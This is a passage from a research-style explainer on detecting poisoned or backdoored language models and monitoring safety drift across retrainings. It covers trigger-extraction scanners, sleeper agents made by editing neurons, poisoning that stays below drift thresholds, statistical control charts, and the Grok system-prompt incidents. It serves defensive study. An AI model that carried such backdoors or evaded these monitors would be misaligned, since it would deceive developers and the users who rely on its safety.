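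Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of another. The uncertainty signal is the fall in entropy, but it appears only after the scanner supplies something close to the trigger.

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the fixed phrase and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 percent. The table compares its detection rate for the fixed phrase with those of two earlier methods. BAIT is designed to reconstruct the planted output, and ICLScan measures how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

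| Model | Number poisoned | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger, but its last step depends on the kind of behaviour it is meant to detect. One score measures whether answers to different questions become alike, and another counts security flaws in code. Both could miss a backdoor that praised a brand in varied language. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the method works best on fixed outputs and cannot scan a model available only through an API.

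The test models were also unusually likely to memorise the trigger, because half of their roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed phrase contained it. Poisoning a few hundred pre-training documents among hundreds of millions might leave much less for the scanner to extract, and its tests did not cover that case.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a backdoor about Harry Potter, whose trigger was an obsessive style of writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The texts were only 30 tokens long and came from a single setting, so the search was weaker than Microsoft's. The result still suggests that a trigger made of a theme or style is harder to extract than a fixed string.

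Some attacks may leave no training examples to extract. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning an agent into a sleeper by editing fewer than ten neurons. Frontier AI agents could detect this by looking for anomalous edits to the weights.

Knowing the planted behaviour helps but is often not enough to find the trigger. Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without this knowledge, partly because every model has countless harmless ones. For instance, asking for an answer in Spanish changes a model's behaviour much as a trigger does. In their tests, two methods that optimise a prompt to produce the known behaviour found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A method that also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusals recovered the trigger 42 percent of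 the time.

Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They worked backwards from the planted action and recovered the trigger in toy models but not in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training a poisoned model with reinforcement learning to output its own trigger.

### When the tester knows the secret prompt

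Someone who knows what to ask can easily detect a poisoned model. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used poisoning to let a dataset's owner prove that somebody had trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a random secret response, then adds poisoned text that teaches the model to connect the two, even though neither appears in the training data.

To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's top predictions. Because the response is random, the chance of a match in a model that never read the data is known exactly. If the owner checks the top ℓ of V possible tokens, each of the n response tokens has a probability of ℓ ÷ V of matching by luck. The probability of at least t matches is:

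p-value = Σ from k = t to n of C(n, k) × (ℓ ÷ V)^k × (1 − ℓ ÷ V)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. The experiment used the top 20 predictions out of 49,136 possible tokens, so each token has about a 0.04 percent chance of matching at random. If three of five tokens match, the p-value is already about 7 in 10 billion.

Bouaziz and colleagues used four secret responses of five tokens each on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵. Poisoned text made up less than 0.005 percent of the training tokens, and benchmark scores did not change significantly. The owner needed only the most likely tokens at each step, which some commercial services provide, and did not need a reference model or access to the weights.

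A defender facing an unknown attacker has none of these advantages. A tester can try all of the about 50,000 possible single-token triggers, but not the about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers. The defender also has no random response for which to calculate an exact false-alarm rate, so must estimate it from clean models.

### Which backdoors the three signals could catch

The chance of catching the model depends mostly on how often the trigger occurs in ordinary text. If it appears in one prompt in 100, as a common subject might, a panel of 1,000 representative prompts will contain about ten examples. A tester who compares individual answers with the reference model's could notice reversed preferences or new refusals in those ten. If the trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, the same panel has only about a 10 percent chance of containing it.

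A service that answers a million prompts a day would still receive that rarer trigger about 100 times daily. Monitoring live answers is therefore more likely to catch it than testing before release, although some users will already have received planted answers. Wang and colleagues' check for long runs of near-certain tokens could work here if the planted output is fixed text.

A tester can also look for contextual triggers by repeating the panel with different dates, user descriptions, closing questions and signs of deployment. This would have exposed the year-based backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* and the everyday question used as a trigger in *POISONBENCH*. Clean models also respond to context, so the tester has to run the same variations on a clean version of the model and compare the results.

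Crude backdoors may be visible without any of this, because the model resists jailbreaks less well or gives planted answers to clean prompts. A backdoor triggered by a rare, exact string is much harder to catch if the attacker has also trained the model to behave normally on near-misses and varied clean prompts. Its response priorities, uncertainty and safety filtering could then all look normal until someone enters the string.

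The evidence that backdoored models behave normally without the trigger comes mostly from counting answers, refusals or insecure programs. Researchers have largely not tested whether the probabilities behind those outputs also stay normal. Comparing log-probabilities on the same clean prompts in backdoored models and matched controls would show whether the probabilities shift even when the counts do not.

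## How can slow drift be tracked from one retraining to the next?

Log-probabilities can shift while a model's answers still look the same, so outsiders can use them to detect an unannounced update cheaply. A developer who retrains a model every few weeks knows it has changed, but needs to find out whether small shifts in preferences, certainty or refusals are accumulating over many versions.

### Detecting any change at all

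In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. The share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52 to 10 percent. The study openly compared two different versions, although Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite it in *Test Before You Deploy* as drift without a change of version. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the 2023 study also included something close to a null test, in which the same version gave different answers 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time when asked again.

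Comparisons like this need many written answers, so frequent checks are expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a test that needs only one token of output:

1. The tester sends the model a single letter, "x", and asks for one token along with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.
2. The tester repeats this several times. The numbers vary slightly even if the model is unchanged, because servers process requests in batches of different sizes and on different chips.
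3. At a later date, the tester collects a second set of responses and calculates how far each token's average log-probability has moved.
4. A permutation test shuffles all the responses into two random groups many times. If the shuffled groups almost never differ as much as the real ones, the model has probably changed.

The measure in the third step is the average movement over all the tokens seen:

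difference = Σ |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after| ÷ number of tokens

To test the method, the researchers made 58 altered copies of each of five models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. The table compares the method with two others. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
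| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of written answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two AUROCs overlap heavily, so the one-token test isn't clearly more accurate than the algebra questions, but it is over 2,000 times cheaper. All three methods detected low-rank fine-tuning poorly. In a small Qwen model, one step of low-rank fine-tuning changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

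Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 live endpoints (models as served by particular providers) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of the providers they contacted, two did not reply and two would not give details, so it is unclear how many of these changes were real. Their alarm compared each day's responses with those of the day before, so it would probably have missed a change spread over several weeks.

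The method's main limitation is that it needs log-probabilities, which only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a test that needs only the output text. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most probable token. But if two tokens are nearly tied, tiny numerical fluctuations determine which one it chooses, and the answer varies from run to run. Even a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

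The tester finds tied prompts by sending random short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. The researchers recorded 50 answers to each of five tied prompts, then requested three new answers to each whenever they checked the model. If a prompt is still evenly tied, its three new answers will be identical a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens for all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

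This test had an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, while the best other text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. It worked on most live services because the researchers found tied prompts for 73 to 78 percent of 131 endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, the replacement of a Mistral model with a newer and larger one.

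Neither test identifies the cause of a change, which could be poison, a new system prompt or a server fault. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, and at their peak affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The tests can also detect a single step of fine-tuning, so they would flag almost every retraining, clean or poisoned. They are most useful between announced updates, when any change is suspicious. The text-only test is especially poor at measuring gradual drift, because once a prompt's tie has broken, it reveals little about how far the model moves afterwards.

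### Why comparing each version with the last one fails

Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and loses half a percentage point at every retraining. A tester who puts 1,000 requests to each version measures each rate with a standard error of 0.95 points. The standard error of the difference between two versions is larger:

√(2 × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0134, or 1.34 points

Each retraining therefore lowers the refusal rate by only about 0.4 standard errors. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 7 percent of these retrainings. Over 20 retrainings, the refusal rate would fall from 90 to 80 percent, but the tester would get only one or two alarms, about as many as if nothing had changed.

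*RADE* measures drift by counting changed outcomes between consecutive versions. An attacker who can add a little poison at each retraining could stay below this measure's threshold indefinitely. The same is true of any release check that tests only whether the new version is about as safe as the one before.

Some evidence suggests that small losses in safety accumulate during training even without an attacker. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B while fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples from a harmless dataset. As training continued, the weights moved further in a direction associated with dangerous answers, and the model became less safe. This happened within one training run, so it doesn't establish that losses keep building up over separate retrainings.

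Developers can track slow drift by comparing every version with the same reference model. In the example, the gap grows to 2.5 points by the fifth retraining and 5 points by the tenth.

### Adding up small changes

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, goes further by combining the evidence from all the versions so far. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) credits the method to E. S. Page, who published it in 1954, and notes its long use in industrial quality control. After each retraining, the tester updates a running total:

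S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the drop from the baseline, measured in standard errors, and k is an allowance that the tester subtracts each time so that small random deviations don't build up. k is usually half the shift the tester wants to detect quickly. The total can't go below zero, so a long run of good results can't offset a later decline.

The table applies this to the example, with k = 0.5 and an alarm when the total exceeds 4. It leaves out noise and treats the baseline as known exactly, so the standard error is that of a single version, 0.95 points.

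| Retraining | Refusal rate | Drop from baseline, x_t | Running total, S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 89.0% | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 88.5% | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 88.0% | 2.11 | 3.27 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 2.64 | 5.41 |

Without random noise, the alarm comes at the fifth retraining. With noise, it could come earlier or later, but the chance of an alarm is at least 73 percent by the fifth retraining and 95 percent by the sixth. If the model isn't drifting, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in about 340 versions. At the fastest pace described earlier, about 1,750 versions a year, a developer would get roughly five false alarms a year from this one chart.

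The baseline has to be much more precise than the later measurements. Suppose the tester measured it with a single run of 1,000 requests and the result was one standard error too high. Every later version would seem to have dropped by one standard error, and the chart would raise a false alarm after about eight versions on average. Testing the reference model on 20 times as many requests would reduce the baseline's standard error to about a fifth of its single-run value.

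Clean updates also move the refusal rate, so sampling error alone understates the noise. If the rate in clean versions varies around the baseline with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the tester includes this variation in the units of x_t, the alarm in the example comes at the eighth retraining instead of the fifth. This assumes that clean changes cancel out. If each version builds on the previous one, clean changes can accumulate too, and the chart will respond to them as it would to poison.

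After an alarm, developers will want to know when the drift began so they can decide which training data to inspect. The last time the total was zero gives a rough estimate, but it can be misleading. In an example in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the mean rises at the eighth observation and the alarm comes at the twelfth, but the total was last zero at the first observation. Developers should therefore inspect some data from before and after the estimated start.

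An alarm level that works for one model may not work for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used CUSUM charts to look for decline within long conversations. The researchers developed their rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The chart flagged 6 of 18 drifting conversations in Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. In ordinary conversations, the decline began at the first turn, before the baseline period meant to define normal behaviour. A developer faces the same problem if the reference model is already poisoned, because the chart measures only change since the baseline.

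### Giving recent versions more weight

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is an alternative to a running total. The university course notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* trace it to a 1959 paper by Roberts. The tester chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and updates the average after each version:

z_t = λ × x_t + (1 − λ) × z_(t−1)

With λ at 0.2, the newest version counts for 20 percent of the average, the one before it for 16 percent, and so on. The tester raises an alarm when the average moves further from zero than this limit:

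limit = L × √(λ ÷ (2 − λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)))

L sets how often false alarms occur. With λ at 0.2 and L at 2.938, the average in the refusal example is just below the limit at the fourth retraining. At the fifth, the average reaches 1.22 and the limit is 0.93, so this chart raises the alarm at the same retraining as the CUSUM chart.

The next table, from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares the average number of measurements three charts need before an alarm when the true value shifts once and stays at its new level. The simple chart tests each version separately and raises an alarm if that version's measurement is more than three standard errors from the baseline. All three charts test for changes in both directions, and the CUSUM alarm level is 5.

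| Size of shift, standard errors | Simple chart | CUSUM | EWMA, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM and EWMA perform almost identically, and both detect small lasting shifts about four times faster than the simple chart. Their advantage is smaller for steady drift, because the gap soon grows large enough for any chart to detect. In the refusal example, the simple chart would raise an alarm at the sixth retraining, one retraining later than the others. Most of the improvement over comparing consecutive versions therefore comes from keeping a fixed baseline.

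### Tests that allow repeated looks

An ordinary significance test is designed for one look at the data. If a tester runs a separate test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate on each of 20 clean versions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. The same problem arises within a single version if the tester checks the results after every batch of prompts and stops as soon as they look significant.

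Confidence sequences let a tester check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at one planned moment. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct a series of intervals with at least a 95 percent chance that every one contains the true value, however long testing continues. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one as a result.

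*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) uses these sequences to monitor a model's accuracy or calibration. The method raises an alarm only if performance has worsened by more than a chosen tolerance, so harmless shifts don't trigger it. The paper studied a fixed model with changing inputs, but a tester could compare new versions with a reference model in the same way, using the same kind of prompts.

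Another approach uses e-values, which measure evidence as winnings from a series of bets. Suppose a tester starts with imaginary wealth of 1 and puts each request to both the reference model and the new version. If only the reference model refuses (a lost refusal), the tester multiplies the wealth by 1.2. If only the new version refuses (a new refusal), the tester multiplies it by 0.8. Otherwise it stays the same. If lost and new refusals are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1, so a tester who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, however many requests they test. If lost refusals are three times as common as new ones, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 37 requests on which the versions differ.

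Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply this method to any behaviour that a scorer can rate from 0 to 1. A small neural network learns from earlier answers which differences in score to bet on. The multiplier for each prompt is:

multiplier = (1 + bet on the old model's score − bet on the new model's score) ÷ e^ε

The tolerance ε is the amount of change the tester will accept. Setting it to zero makes the test respond to any change.

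The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models to remove their safety training, saved ten copies of each along the way, and compared the toxicity of each copy's answers with the original model's. With up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the Llama copies closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time, and it needed fewer answers to detect larger changes. False alarms stayed below 5 percent in 24 repeated tests per model, which are too few to measure such a low rate precisely. The mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on those repeats.

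In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) test whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. They include the third conclusion because failing to find a change doesn't show that there is none. A language-model judge assesses both versions on every prompt, and people label a small sample to correct the judge's errors. The chance of a wrong conclusion stays below a chosen limit no matter when the labelling stops.

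Their results also give a reason not to check only the prompts on which the judge is unsure. If the judge is 99 percent confident about a prompt, a standard sampling method will rarely select it for human labelling. One surprising label would then have an enormous effect on the estimate, so the test has to bet cautiously. In simulations, the standard method needed more human labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3 to 99.9 percent. Zhou and colleagues studied accuracy, but the same three-way test would work for refusals, where an answer can also be lost, gained or unchanged.

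### Watching many topics at once

Poison often affects only one topic, so a tester needs a separate chart for each signal on each topic. Tracking three signals across 100 topics takes 300 charts. If each chart raises a false alarm about once every 340 releases, the tester can expect an average of nearly one false alarm per release.

Raising the CUSUM alarm level from 4 to about 9.7 brings the 300 charts together back to about one false alarm in 340 versions. For drift like that in the refusal example, the alarm would then come at the seventh retraining instead of the fifth. That timing assumes 1,000 requests on every topic. With only ten requests per topic, a loss of half a point is about 0.05 standard errors, and the tester could realistically detect only large changes, such as the planted refusals described earlier.

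A stricter alarm level is meant to avoid even one false alarm among hundreds of charts. A tester who has time to investigate a few false alarms may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that this becomes difficult when monitoring has no fixed end. One method controls the rate by raising its alarm level over time, so it can be very slow to detect a late change.

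*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proposes another solution. Each topic has its own e-detector, a version of the betting method that starts a new series of bets at every observation, so gains after a late change don't first have to offset losses from years of clean updates. The floor at zero in a CUSUM chart has a similar effect. At each release, the tester applies a rule for multiple comparisons to all the detectors' values. The method limits errors relative to how long the monitoring has run, but doesn't guarantee a fixed false discovery rate indefinitely.

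Such rules can require less evidence for each topic when several change together. Under one common rule for e-values, with 100 topics and a 5 percent limit on false discoveries, a single topic needs an e-value of 2,000 to count as changed. If ten topics change at once, each needs only 200. This would help detect poison that weakens refusals across related subjects, but not poison aimed at one subject.

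### A panel for all three signals

The table lists checks that a developer could run on every version. The stored text in the last row helps the developer distinguish a change in the filter from a change in the language model.

| Signal | Prompts | Measurements to chart |
|---|---|---|
| Response prioritisation | Forced choices, in both orders and several wordings | Margin for each pair, number of reversed pairs |
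| Uncertainty | Questions with known answers, grouped by subject | Token confidence, calibration error, rate of "I don't know" |
| The model's refusals | Harmful and harmless requests near the reference model's boundary | Refusals by topic, sensitivity and criterion |
| The safety filter | Stored requests and answers, plus the new version's answers | Scores on the stored text, scores on the new answers |

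*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* describes a CUSUM chart for calibration, which could be used for the second row. The paper tests it on image classification, not on language models.

Combining the measurements into one score would hide narrow changes. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for measuring and repairing safety drift, averages refusal rates over seven benchmarks, so a drop of 14 points on one would lower the average by only 2. It keeps over-refusal separate, so a model can't appear safer by refusing harmless requests.

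The panel should contain both fixed and fresh prompts, as *RADE* recommends. Fixed prompts give more precise comparisons because differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose random variation changes the outcome of 3 percent of 1,000 fixed requests between two versions with no real change in behaviour. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.55 percentage points, compared with 1.34 for two separate sets of requests. But fixed prompts can end up in the training data, especially if the developer trains on conversations from a live service. The model may then behave well on those prompts and badly elsewhere.

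Fresh prompts avoid that problem, but each new set may be easier or harder than the last. The tester must therefore run the reference model on them too, which requires a frozen copy of its weights. Saved answers are enough only for the fixed prompts. An outside tester who relies on a provider's old version can no longer make this comparison once the provider withdraws that version.

The judge has to stay the same as well. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-4o as the judge. The effect under study averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026. When the researchers repeated the experiment in June with the same procedure and the same dated model name, the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. They concluded that the provider must have changed the model silently. The zeros could also have come from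 another failure, such as one in the software that reads the judge's answers, but either fault would ruin a drift chart.

A developer can avoid this by running an openly available judge on its own computers. Any judge should rescore a stored set of old answers at each release. If the new scores differ from the earlier ones, the judge has changed.

For every run, the tester should record the model's exact name, the date, the system prompt, the temperature, the input format, the filter's threshold and the reasoning settings. The reasoning settings matter most, because the same poisoned weights can show large drift in one reasoning mode and almost none in the other, as in Kaplan's experiments. The panel should therefore run in both modes if possible. Some services make this difficult. When Chauvin and colleagues studied endpoints without log-probabilities, they had to give certain models tokens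 for reasoning before they would answer, and they could not see the first token from two endpoints that hid the reasoning.

Some of the prompts should stay secret, because an attacker who knew them all could train the model to behave normally on them. A provider could also recognise an outside tester's queries and answer them with an old version of the model. Comparing results on the secret and known prompts can expose this. With 300 secret and 700 known prompts and a refusal rate near 90 percent, the tester has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 6 percentage points between the two groups' refusal rates. Sending a secret prompt to a hosted service reveals it to the provider, so an outside tester has to replace the secret prompts regularly.

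Chishti and colleagues suggest blocking any update that fails to meet a set threshold in any test category. In a trial with 25 coding prompts, they found formatting failures that an overall score would have hidden. They also saw Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change in the servers, but ordinary randomness could explain a single failure. They chose their thresholds by intuition and consider how to choose them an open problem. Control charts make the choice less arbitrary because the developer can set the alarm level based on how many false alarms it is willing to investigate.

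### When to reset the baseline

A baseline eventually becomes outdated. If a developer decides that the model should refuse fewer medical questions, for example, the chart will raise an alarm at every later release. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for systems that keep learning after release.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends discarding an AI agent's baseline whenever the provider releases a new version of the underlying model. The agent stops work until it passes a new validation, which also produces the new baseline. This makes sense for detecting faults within one version, since the old measurements may no longer be comparable. But it would be dangerous as a defence against slow poisoning, because each new baseline would include all the drift so far.

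In the refusal example, if the tester resets the baseline and the running total after every fourth retraining, the total climbs to 3.27 each time and then returns to zero. If we ignore noise, it never reaches the alarm threshold of 4, so the refusal rate can keep falling indefinitely without setting off the alarm.

A developer should reset a baseline only for a specific, documented reason, such as a deliberate change of policy, and only for the measurements that the change was meant to affect. Passing the usual tests isn't enough reason, because a slowly drifting model can pass them too. The developer should also keep the original reference model and chart each version against it. A second chart can compare each version with the newer baseline. If the second chart stays level while the gap from the original grows by more than the approved changes explain, the resets are hiding drift.

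A tester who replaces the prompts or the judge also needs a new baseline, which they can get by running the old reference model through the new test.

After a reset or a repair, the developer can make the chart more sensitive by starting the total at half the alarm level instead of zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, with an alarm level of 5 this reduces the average number of measurements needed to detect a shift of one standard error from 10.4 to 6.4. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, going from one in 465 measurements to one in 430.

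### Jumps that give no warning

These charts all work best when a change is gradual or lasts long enough to accumulate. Before the abrupt jumps that Churina and colleagues observed, a chart of wrong answers would have had nothing to accumulate, and extending the trend would have predicted no change.

CUSUM also detects large jumps more slowly than a simple chart. For a shift of five standard errors, it takes 1.7 measurements on average, while the simple chart almost always raises an alarm at the first. The textbook chapter therefore recommends running both.

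Charts of overall rates are slowest to detect a jump that affects only one topic. If one retraining makes the model answer ten requests on that topic that it used to refuse, out of 1,000 harmful requests overall, the overall refusal rate drops by about one standard error. Without noise, a CUSUM chart of that rate would raise an alarm only at the eighth version after the jump, while a separate count for the topic would show the change immediately.

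Plotting the margin for each question could give earlier warning of a reversed fact than counting wrong answers, unless the margin collapses within a single retraining.

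## Can a monitor tell poisoning from an ordinary update?

A control chart can show that a model's behaviour has changed, but not why. Response priorities, certainty and refusals also change when a developer trains on harmless data, changes a safety policy, compresses the weights, switches servers or edits the system prompt.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the first clear evidence about fine-tuning on harmless data in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models for one pass on public datasets of everyday instructions, then gave the models 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

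| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | 0% | 18.8% |

In both models, the damage was consistently greater for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other requests. A change concentrated in a few topics is therefore not proof of poisoning.

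Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 low-rank fine-tunes of the seven main models, while training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly left them intact. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after training on GSM8K, but the versions of that model that Cao and colleagues trained on the same data still refused almost everything. Different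 training settings or test requests may explain the conflict. A developer can't assume that training on a narrow, technical dataset will leave refusals intact.

Chance also has a large effect on compliance. When Cao and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with three random seeds, compliance typically differed by 5 points between runs, and by as much as 26.

### Compression, servers and new policies

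Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it needs less memory. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with copies that stored most weights in 4 bits instead of 16. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0 to 34.8 percent after compression. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, and the compressed Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2 percent of the time, up from 18.0. The third model didn't change significantly in either test. *Q-resafe* (2025), by contrast, reports that every compression method it covered made models less safe. Because these results differ, a monitor can't correct for compression by subtracting a fixed amount from the change it measures.

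Even very mild compression can look like drift on some measures. In the test with supplied openings, 8-bit copies received a different verdict from the original on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, although the overall rate of harmful answers did not change significantly. *RADE*'s count of changed outcomes would have included all of those differences.

Compression affects uncertainty too. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which 4-bit rounding lowered confidence in correct answers and raised calibration error. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) recommends calibrating uncertainty thresholds on the compressed model that will be deployed.

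Kaplan found that identical weights can also score slightly differently on different servers. A customer who sees only a hosted service has little chance of distinguishing such a difference from the effects of new weights, a new safety policy or random variation. Chishti and colleagues treat the problem as unsolved.

Some changes are deliberate and harmless. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had acted to ban hate speech before its chatbot Grok posts on X, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). A tester tracking blocked responses by topic could have seen a sudden rise on one subject, as they might if someone had poisoned the model to refuse requests on that subject.

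### The Grok incidents

xAI made that change because Grok's answers had gone badly wrong. It was the third time in 2025 that the company had blamed such a problem on Grok's instructions or the code around the model.

In February, Grok briefly stopped using sources that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without approval.

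In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI admitted that its review process for prompt changes had been bypassed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish its prompts and, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports, to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

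In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. It said the update was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model".

The Grok team found the cause by experimenting with the instructions. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, the problem came from three lines, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison had earlier guessed at different lines, based on the prompts xAI had published. He later found that those prompts had never included the line about political correctness, so his guess had little chance of being right.

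The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubts that the prompt was the whole explanation, because a small prompt edit doesn't make other companies' models racist. Grok's training may have made it unusually susceptible to such edits, even if nobody changed its weights that week.

The New York Times tested the effect of the prompts more directly by asking Grok 41 political questions through the API, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right and about a third to the left, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version without these prompts gave much more neutral answers.

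A forced-choice panel run on the public chatbot could have caught these shifts in response prioritisation. They were sudden and, in February and May, confined to one subject that an insider had chosen, as they would be in targeted poisoning. An alarm would have been justified, but a search of the training data would have found nothing because the change was in the system prompt. A panel that tested the model without that prompt would have missed it.

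### How many alarms would be real

Suppose one update in 1,000 is poisoned, and a monitor misses 1.8 percent of poisoned updates and falsely flags 2.0 percent of clean ones. These are the error rates of Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor. Out of 100,000 updates, 100 are poisoned and the monitor catches about 98 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones:

share of alarms that are real = 98.2 ÷ (98.2 + 1,998) ≈ 4.7 percent

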